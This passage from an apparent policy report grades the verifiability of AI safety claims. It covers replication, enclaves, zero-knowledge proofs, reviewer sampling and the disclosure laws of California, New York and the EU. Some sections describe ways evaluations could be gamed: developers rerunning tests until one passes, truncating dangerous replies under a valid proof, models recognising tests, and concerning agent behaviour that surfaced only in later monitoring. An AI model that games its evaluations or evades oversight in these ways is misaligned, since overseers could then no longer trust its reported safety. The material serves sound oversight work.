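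| Review of the developer's evidence | C | Reviewers' time and reruns | The developer chose the test |
| Secure enclave or zero-knowledge proof | B with an outside body's test, C with the developer's | A few percent for enclaves, about 40 to 90 times the computing for proofs | It vouches for a calculation, not for its meaning |

### Publishing everything needed for a rerun

A replication package contains a test's tasks, code, prompts, settings and scoring method, and the transcripts of what the model did. If the package is complete and customers can use the model version the developer tested, the claim can earn an A.

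Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite provides some of the details outsiders need to check its results. Google gives the exact name of the model version in its public interface, and says it used the default sampling settings and averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. But Google's (2026) results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, published two months later, include one coding benchmark run on "an internal version of the Antigravity harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. Outsiders without that software can only approximate the test.

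Transcripts let critics recompute the scores and can reveal a broken task or failed tool that made the model look weak. They can't show that the model wrote them, so they can't replace a rerun of the evaluation.

Even a perfect package won't reproduce the same answers word for word. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that computers round numbers as they run a language model, and the rounding depends on the software and on how many requests the machine handles together. A difference in rounding can change one token, which then changes every later token. Developers should therefore publish how much their scores varied between runs, so that outsiders can tell whether a score three points lower is ordinary variation or a sign of misreporting.

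Publishing a test's tasks lets outsiders rerun it, but later models may train on those tasks, which would make their scores unreliable. Whoever reruns the test also pays for the computing, but this is usually a smaller drawback. A developer can limit the damage to the test by publishing half of the tasks and keeping the other half private. If a later model does much better on the published half, it probably trained on those tasks.

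### Private test sets

An outside body can write its own questions, keep them secret and use them to test each new model. If it publishes the results, they earn a B.

Readers can't examine questions that are still in use, but the body running the test can publish their number and format, and release old questions after retiring them. It can also publish a hash of the test before using it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. When the body releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results.

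Secret test questions are most at risk of leaking the first time an evaluator uses them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the two usual options. The evaluator can send its questions to the developer, which might then see them, or the developer can hand over the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model and that a competitor could copy. Evaluators have mostly sent the questions and relied on contracts and on promises not to log them. Those promises may well be honest, but the evaluator cannot confirm this. Writing new questions for every round avoids the problem but is expensive when only specialists can write them.

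### Access for outside evaluators

What an outside tester can find depends on how much of the model it can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester can use | What it allows | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finding dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Lowest |
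| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the probability of each possible next token | More precise measurement from the same number of questions | Testers could work out the model's size and design |
| White-box | All internal values, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Finding abilities that prompting alone doesn't bring out | Theft or misuse of the model |

Probabilities help because a single answer carries little information. If a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right option, a grey-box tester can record that probability, whereas a black-box tester who asks once records only whether the answer was right.

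Black-box access can go beyond what the public gets. SecureBio, for example, tested a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external filters switched off. Testers who must wait for the public release get the product with its safeguards on, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for a firm conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues group model access, information and time into three tiers, AL1 to AL3 (unrelated to AI Assurance Levels). AL1 offers black-box access and minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL3 offers white-box access and comprehensive information, for a model whose abilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the results.

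Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or investigate strange results.

Government institutes can work quickly, however. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American tester with access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. An evaluation like this should earn a B, because the institute ran its own tests and published an alarming finding. But *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*,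 published by the institute, describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end them.

The right to publish matters more for the grade than the depth of access. A tester with black-box access and freedom to publish can produce a B, while one with white-box access that can't publish may help the developer but leaves the public claim at a D or an E. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards developers could use. These are reasonable for weights and trade secrets but should leave the tester free to publish its conclusions. METR approved the final text on Mythos 5.2 after Anthropic had been able to edit it. A developer could go further by agreeing, before the first test, that the evaluator may publish whatever it finds.

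Wider access takes up developers' staff time and creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing from other industries, with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. These measures seem adequate for documents. Stolen weights would be a much worse loss because nobody can recall them. But developers can let testers use some grey-box and white-box tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

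### Reviewing the developer's evidence

A reviewer with access to a developer's records can read transcripts, recompute scores and rerun some of the evaluations, which can raise the claim's grade to C. Rerunning everything would be expensive, so the reviewer needs to know how large a sample is enough.

Suppose that a share m of the evaluations are misreported and the reviewer reruns n of them at random. Each rerun has a chance of 1 − m of landing on an honest result. By the binomial formula, the chance of catching at least one misreport is:

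P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 10% of evaluation results are misreported, a reviewer who reruns n evaluations chosen at random has about a 0.9ⁿ chance of missing every misreported result. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewer needs 0.9ⁿ to be at most 0.05. That gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, so the reviewer must rerun 29 evaluations.

| Share misreported | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
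|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a very long list of evaluations. On a short list the reviewer needs fewer reruns, because each accurate result ruled out makes the next draw more likely to be a misreport. For example, 21 reruns are enough for 40 evaluations with four misreports, and 25 are enough for 100 evaluations with ten.

The formula also holds only if a rerun always exposes a misreport. If a rerun does so only half the time, perhaps because the developer exaggerated by little more than the normal variation between runs, the reviewer needs 59 reruns instead of 29. A stricter tolerance would catch more exaggeration but also flag some honest results. If an honest result fails its rerun 2% of the time, 29 reruns have a 44% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reviewers should therefore rerun a mismatched result a second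 time before accusing the developer.

Random sampling is bad at finding a single false result. If only one of 40 evaluations is misreported, the reviewer must rerun 38 for a 95% chance of finding it. A safety verdict can easily depend on one evaluation, so it makes more sense to rerun every evaluation whose result could reverse the verdict and to sample only the rest.

The developer must also hand over all its results before anyone draws the sample, and must have no say in the draw. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking that an AI provider runs the model it advertises, applies the same formula to a provider that can discard an unlucky sample and try again. It allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the total chance of successful cheating to stay below one in a trillion. With those settings, catching a provider that falsifies 10% of its computation takes 691 samples from each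 pool of work instead of 29.

Some evaluations are too expensive to repeat, such as a trial in which novices spend days planning laboratory work. In these cases, the reviewer can regrade a sample of the participants' saved work, which checks the grading but not how the developer ran the trial.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other can use one:

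1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the fingerprint and the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test, which only the enclave can decrypt.
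4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
6. Customers who later use the model in an enclave can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

The last step would settle whether the tested copy is the released one.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in the enclave on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed version, which also had more room for context, answered 58.9% correctly.

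Enclaves on graphics processors have since removed most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a slowdown of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, though standard setups lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low number, but Chrapek and Copik are at ETH Zurich and their figure isn't much higher. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed, not whether the enclave resists attack.

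The first trial with a commercial model took place in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used unreleased prompts from the Singapore institute and from MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. The testers could not see Google's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses. In a similar trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute had no secrets to protect because they used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

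Results from such a trial can earn a B because outside bodies chose the prompts. The prompts also remain usable for the next model. This largely solves the problem with private test sets. If a developer runs its own secret test in an enclave, the claim can earn at most a C, and only after an outside body has examined the test and checked the signed statement.

Users of an enclave still have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Researchers have broken into enclaves through side channels and by tampering with memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could leak the weights or the questions. In the 2026 trial the enclaves also ran in Google's cloud, so a sceptic would have to believe that Google could not get around the enclaves' protections. Flash-Lite is also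 a small model, and Asad and Grunseid used up to eight processors in one computer and did not measure models spread across several computers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that a particular set of weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives a more everyday reason to want such proofs: users currently can't check whether the model answering them is the one the developer claims.

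A typical proof works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of hash that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It rewrites the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, so that rounding always gives the same result.
3. It runs the model on a prompt and records every intermediate value. The proof system expresses the calculation as equations that all hold only if every step is correct.
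4. Random challenges, which the developer can't choose, combine the equations in ways that would almost certainly expose a false step.
5. The verifier checks the developer's responses against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Random challenges work because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a prover claims A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 5), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (45, 61), and A(Br) and Cr are both (167, 379), so the claim passes. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would have been (167, 384) and the check would have failed. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes a trillion products,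 while this check takes 300 million. Real proof systems use more complex challenges, which also work on numbers the verifier never sees.

To prove a test score, the developer proves that the model produced each answer and then that the answers were scored correctly. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) did this for a range of models with private weights and public test questions. This is much harder for language models because of their size. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2 took 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

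Three systems from November 2026 are much faster or cover much larger models. Anthropic built FlashProve, and Solberg and Song, who built the other two, both describe it:

| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model measured | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second | One proof in 450 seconds |
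| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times | Depends on the number of samples |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it checks | Every step of a whole-number version | Every step of a whole-number version | Random samples of the model as deployed |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives nearly the same overhead for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times. Proving every customer's request would be far too expensive at that overhead, but proving a safety test may be affordable. At Sable's measured cost of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a test with 500 questions of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one graphics processor. An auditor could check the proofs in under three hours on one processor core.

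However, Sable's proofs leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs, the number needed for only 38 runs of that test, would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. It also can't handle long tasks, since the longest text in Solberg's measurements was 16,384 tokens and Anthropic's RNA test allows a million.

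Sable and FlashProve also prove claims about a converted version of the model, not the original. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 7% to 9% of positions. Scores on ordinary benchmarks change less than these figures suggest. Solberg's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But nobody seems to have checked whether the conversion preserves refusals equally well. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. In a safety test, a dishonest developer could cut off a dangerous answer after its harmless opening sentence and still have a valid proof.

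Song avoids the conversion by checking samples of the real calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which is the system's purpose, but not strict enough for a safety test, where changing a few words can turn compliance into refusal. For now, a developer has to choose between an exact proof about a slightly different model and a looser one about the actual model.

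On the five-grade scale, a proof of the developer's own test earns a C once an outside body has verified it. It doesn't earn an A even if the questions are public, because outsiders still can't change a prompt and see what happens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve has been described as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

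### Whether a proof supports the safety claim

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that technical verification can make accountability worse. Researchers must turn a messy governance question into something a computer can calculate before they can verify it with cryptography or statistics. Paris and colleagues examined the assumptions behind this step and concluded that existing methods contain systematic fallacies. These leave loopholes for dishonest developers, whom people then trust because a proof exists.

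The compression step in *Attestable Audits* shows how a safety claim could be false even if every signature is genuine. A developer that can't fit its model into an enclave may test a compressed copy, and the enclave certifies that the copy came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But compression can weaken a model, so the copy could fall below a danger threshold that the original exceeds.

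A developer could also exploit chance. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer runs the test 20 times in private, the model has an 88% chance of passing at least once, and the developer can then publish a valid proof of a passing run. Infinity Q's investors were in a similar position because they had an independent calculation but no assurance about its inputs.

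These loopholes are in the procedure around the proof, and outsiders can close many of them. If the rules require a public log entry before each run starts, a developer can't hide 19 failures. If an outside body picks the test, the developer can't pick an easy one. If customers can match the hash of the model they use with the hash of the one tested, the developer can't test a weakened copy unnoticed. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) already accepted in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that verifiable claims are not sufficient for trustworthy development. Researchers also aren't relying on cryptography alone. *AViD Workshop 2026* covered recomputation and physical sensors as well as enclaves and proofs.

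This reply works for a narrow claim, such as "the model with this hash scored 41% on this test", but not for "the model is safe", because no log or signature can show that the test measures the right danger. Paris and colleagues are therefore right about the claims that matter most to the public. They want to reorient the field towards a mixture of technical and non-technical checks rather than abandon it, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. The weakest-input rule partly accounts for this limit, since even a perfect proof of a score can't raise a claim above a D if the verdict still depends on the developer's own judgement.

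### Material that must stay secret

A claim can't earn an A if its test is too dangerous to publish, but it can still earn a B or a C if a few trusted people can see the material.

The simplest arrangement is to let vetted reviewers read the confidential evidence behind a claim under supervision. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) says this usually means working in a secure building or accepting tight limits on what reviewers may ask, and calls for technical tools that would make such reviews routine. One such tool is an enclave, which can run a hazardous test and release only the score. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot, involving staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, that ran an open model on a set of biology questions inside an H100 enclave. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect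 both sides' data, and intends to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

When an enclave hides an evaluator's prompts from the developer, the developer can't watch for people seeking help with weapons, as it normally would. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could therefore misuse it unnoticed. Institutions that use enclaves for hazardous tests will have to vet their testers carefully or use the enclave's software to limit what testers can take out.

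Tests that depend on human experts can also be hard to check without revealing a secret. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give the example of a company that wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* A sceptical partner could ask the laboratory to repeat the tests, but would need the molecule to do so. Chiesa and colleagues proved that some checks of this kind have no zero-knowledge version, however much computing time the two sides have.

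They also proved that this problem can be avoided if the laboratory or expert signs each answer digitally. The developer could then show that genuine signed answers support its conclusion without disclosing what the expert examined. In Anthropic's biology exercises, for example, each grader could sign their grade for each weapons plan, and Anthropic could prove that the published median came from those grades without revealing the plans. Readers would still have to trust the graders' honesty and expertise, so it would matter a great deal who chose them.

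## What the law requires developers to disclose and have checked

A developer could obey the AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union and still publish nothing better than Grade E claims. California and New York make large developers publish the results of their risk assessments but not the methods, and neither state requires an outsider to check them. The EU's code of practice usually calls for outside evaluators, but the detailed findings go to a regulator and the public may see only a summary.

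| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Much the same as in California | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Must an outsider check it? | No | No | Usually, for developers that follow the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
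| Lowest grade that complies | E | E | E for the public, though the regulator sees more |

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", all of which can go in a system card.

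That extent can be zero. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the duty as covering third-party evaluators "(if any)". An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by LegiPlex, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the bill became law.

The safety part of a minimal report might therefore say only: "We assessed whether the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. It did not reach our threshold. No third parties took part." This invented example would get an E. Anthropic and OpenAI publish far more than this, which is why most of their claims in the sample got a D, but the law doesn't require them to keep doing so.

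A developer can bind itself to more than the law requires. The framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that publishes nothing. If a developer promises in its framework to have an outside body test every new model, the promise becomes enforceable. However, the developer can withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework with a justification, and a cautious lawyer might advise against making it at all.

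SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore still be liable for a statement based on a careless test, even if it sincerely believed the result.

The ban has several gaps:

- Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving weapons, serious crimes by the model or loss of control. A false claim about how often a model cheats on coding tasks would probably fall outside this.
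- The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the law sets penalties only for large ones.
- Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a misled customer can't use the law to recover anything.

Vague claims are also harder to prove false than precise ones. If a developer reports a score of 41% and its records show 61%, the Attorney General has a simple case. But if the developer calls a risk "low", the Attorney General would have to show that no reasonable developer could have thought so.

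Someone must also notice the falsehood. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. But the law creates no inspectors to check for false statements. A case would most likely come from an employee, and SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for addressing serious safety risks who report a suspected violation to the authorities.

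Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they can't improve a public claim's grade.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act will be similar to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that a deal with the governor replaced much of the act's original text with text from the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

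The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The version of the act that Hochul signed in December 2025 banned false or materially misleading statements in the required documents only if the developer made them knowingly, according to National Law Review. A knowing violation is harder to prove than a violation in California, where carelessness can be enough. The final rule is probably closer to California's, since the amendment borrowed so much from that state's law.

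The biggest difference is who will supervise developers. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. A specialised office may ask harder questions than an Attorney General with many other duties. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff should be familiar with firms whose internal models make them look better than they are.

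### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and document the results. The Act itself does not require developers to publish the safety results or get an outside check.

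Both come from the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not follow the code must show the regulator that they comply in some other adequate way. Signatories send a detailed model report to the European Commission's AI Office.

Under the chapter, signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

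1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has good grounds to consider acceptable.
2. The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models can excuse a developer from having its claims checked, even though the developer qualifies partly by using its own unchecked benchmark results to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning, but the public may never see it.

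Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries. A high-level summary without the evaluators' own findings would leave a claim at E, even if the AI Office had a thorough outside test on file. The same test could raise the claim to a B if the evaluators published their results.

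The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover up to €300 million for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, even through negligence. This rule covers information given to the Commission, not claims made to readers of a system card. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

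### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a developer for a false safety statement under any of these laws. New York's act is not yet in force, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, so its lack of public cases is slightly more informative. It could mean that developers are honest, that nobody has detected a falsehood, or that an investigation is still private.

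California's first official report on safety incidents under the law is due from January 2027. It will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a developer's earlier claims.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would add outside checks. Each would have a new Commerce Department regulator set up an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

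| Proposal | Who would check | Power over release | Grade for a developer doing the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | C if the checker must publish what it examined and found, otherwise E |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval | The same |
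| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release | B if the evaluators must publish their own tests, otherwise E |

The grades depend on publication because readers have only the developer's word when a check is confidential. The public would at least know from a licence under the MONITOR Act that somebody had checked the model, but not which claims the checker had examined or whether the model had passed easily.

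The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which already included model cards and independent audits but aimed for uniform national rules rather than different rules in each state. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could confirm that a developer's tests were accurate even if no one had decided what result would be acceptable.

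Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could extend it to every company.

The SAFE AI draft is the strictest. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The sponsors also want civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The system cards of December 2026 will be several model generations old by then.

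A government evaluator is independent of the developer but may still be subject to political influence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If Congress gives the department power over releases, the note on independence beside each grade should also cover the evaluators' political superiors.

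### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company agreed to partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

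The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for technical controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may have little to audit against for the first month.

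An audit of controls also does not have to examine the evidence for any particular safety claim, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still publish only Grade E claims.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security commits its signatories to less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory that never found outside testing appropriate could comply even if its safety claims were graded E. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

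### Whether audits should be compulsory

The usual case against compulsory audits is that they cost too much, that too few people can do them, and that they expose secrets.

Cost is the weakest of these objections for the companies that SB 53 calls large. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest of them 0.2% of its annual revenue. That cost could be a real burden for a small developer, and California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But a revenue threshold solves most of this problem.

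The shortage of auditors is more serious. In January 2026 the best practice reached only AAL-1, and the EU code has an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator. A law that required more audits than qualified people could perform would lead to rushed audits. An auditor with few possible clients may also be reluctant to upset one of them. Still, people will train as auditors only if they expect work, and a law with a fixed starting date would give them a reason to expect it.

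Security is a serious objection mainly when evaluators need a model's weights, and many useful checks don't require them.

Evidence from finance gives some support for relying on disclosure, but in Liao and colleagues' study, the benefit was much larger among banks that disclosed clear figures. SB 53 requires summaries, which are closer to the vague disclosures that helped less.

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies stop disclosing voluntarily when disclosure becomes inconvenient. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked Congress to require independent audits.

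A ban on false statements also deters little if nobody can discover them. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught in a lie that carries a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000, less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. The damage to its reputation could be much greater, but that too depends on getting caught. In the Madison Capital case, SEC examiners found the problem by inspecting the firm, but SB 53 doesn't provide for equivalent inspections.

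The case for compulsory audits therefore seems stronger for large developers, though the shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase audits in, starting with the claims on which a release depends. Legislators could fix the weakest part of the present laws before more auditors are available by requiring developers to publish the number and kind of tasks, the elicitation and scoring methods, and the danger threshold, with exceptions for hazardous details. This would cost developers very little and would move many claims from grade E to grade D.

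## How a high grade can mislead and how grades could be gamed

A Grade A claim can still be wrong about safety, because everyone who reruns a flawed test gets the same misleading result. The questions may have leaked, the testers may not have tried hard enough, the tested version may differ from the product, or the model may have recognised the test. If buyers or regulators came to rely on the grades, developers would have a reason to game them. Some gaming methods that companies used in finance already have counterparts in AI, though little of the evidence shows intent.

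### Leaked test questions

Anyone can rerun HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, on ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from the Chinese company Baidu. The model scores 100%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) explains why that score means little. In the paper's experiment, the model received some solved examples and one test problem, and was allowed to keep writing after it had answered. It wrote out the next problems in order, with their official solutions and even a typo from the original, though none of this text was in the prompt. The model reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way.

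The researchers repeated this with four public models on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the correction also misses any question that a model memorised and didn't write out.

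Xiao and Cheng (2026) are less worried. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, they compared how 47 public models did on original test questions and on paraphrases, where memorising the wording should help less. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The models are several generations old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for those of late 2026. It also matters less for safety claims than for leaderboards, because a safety claim usually compares a score with a threshold, and leaked questions can push a score across it without changing any model's rank.

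Leaked test answers can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on the test. On a test of dangerous knowledge, they make it look more dangerous, so they don't weaken a claim that it stays below a threshold. On a test of honesty or refusals, they make it look better behaved. Where leaks are the concern, there is therefore more reason to doubt a Grade A claim that a model behaves well than one that it lacks a dangerous ability.

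### Weak elicitation

For claims that a model lacks an ability, weak elicitation is the bigger danger. A replication package fixes the prompts, tools and computing budget, so a rerun can confirm the score without showing whether the model could do better with more help. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

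In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in that time. An outsider who repeated the review would probably have missed those behaviours too.

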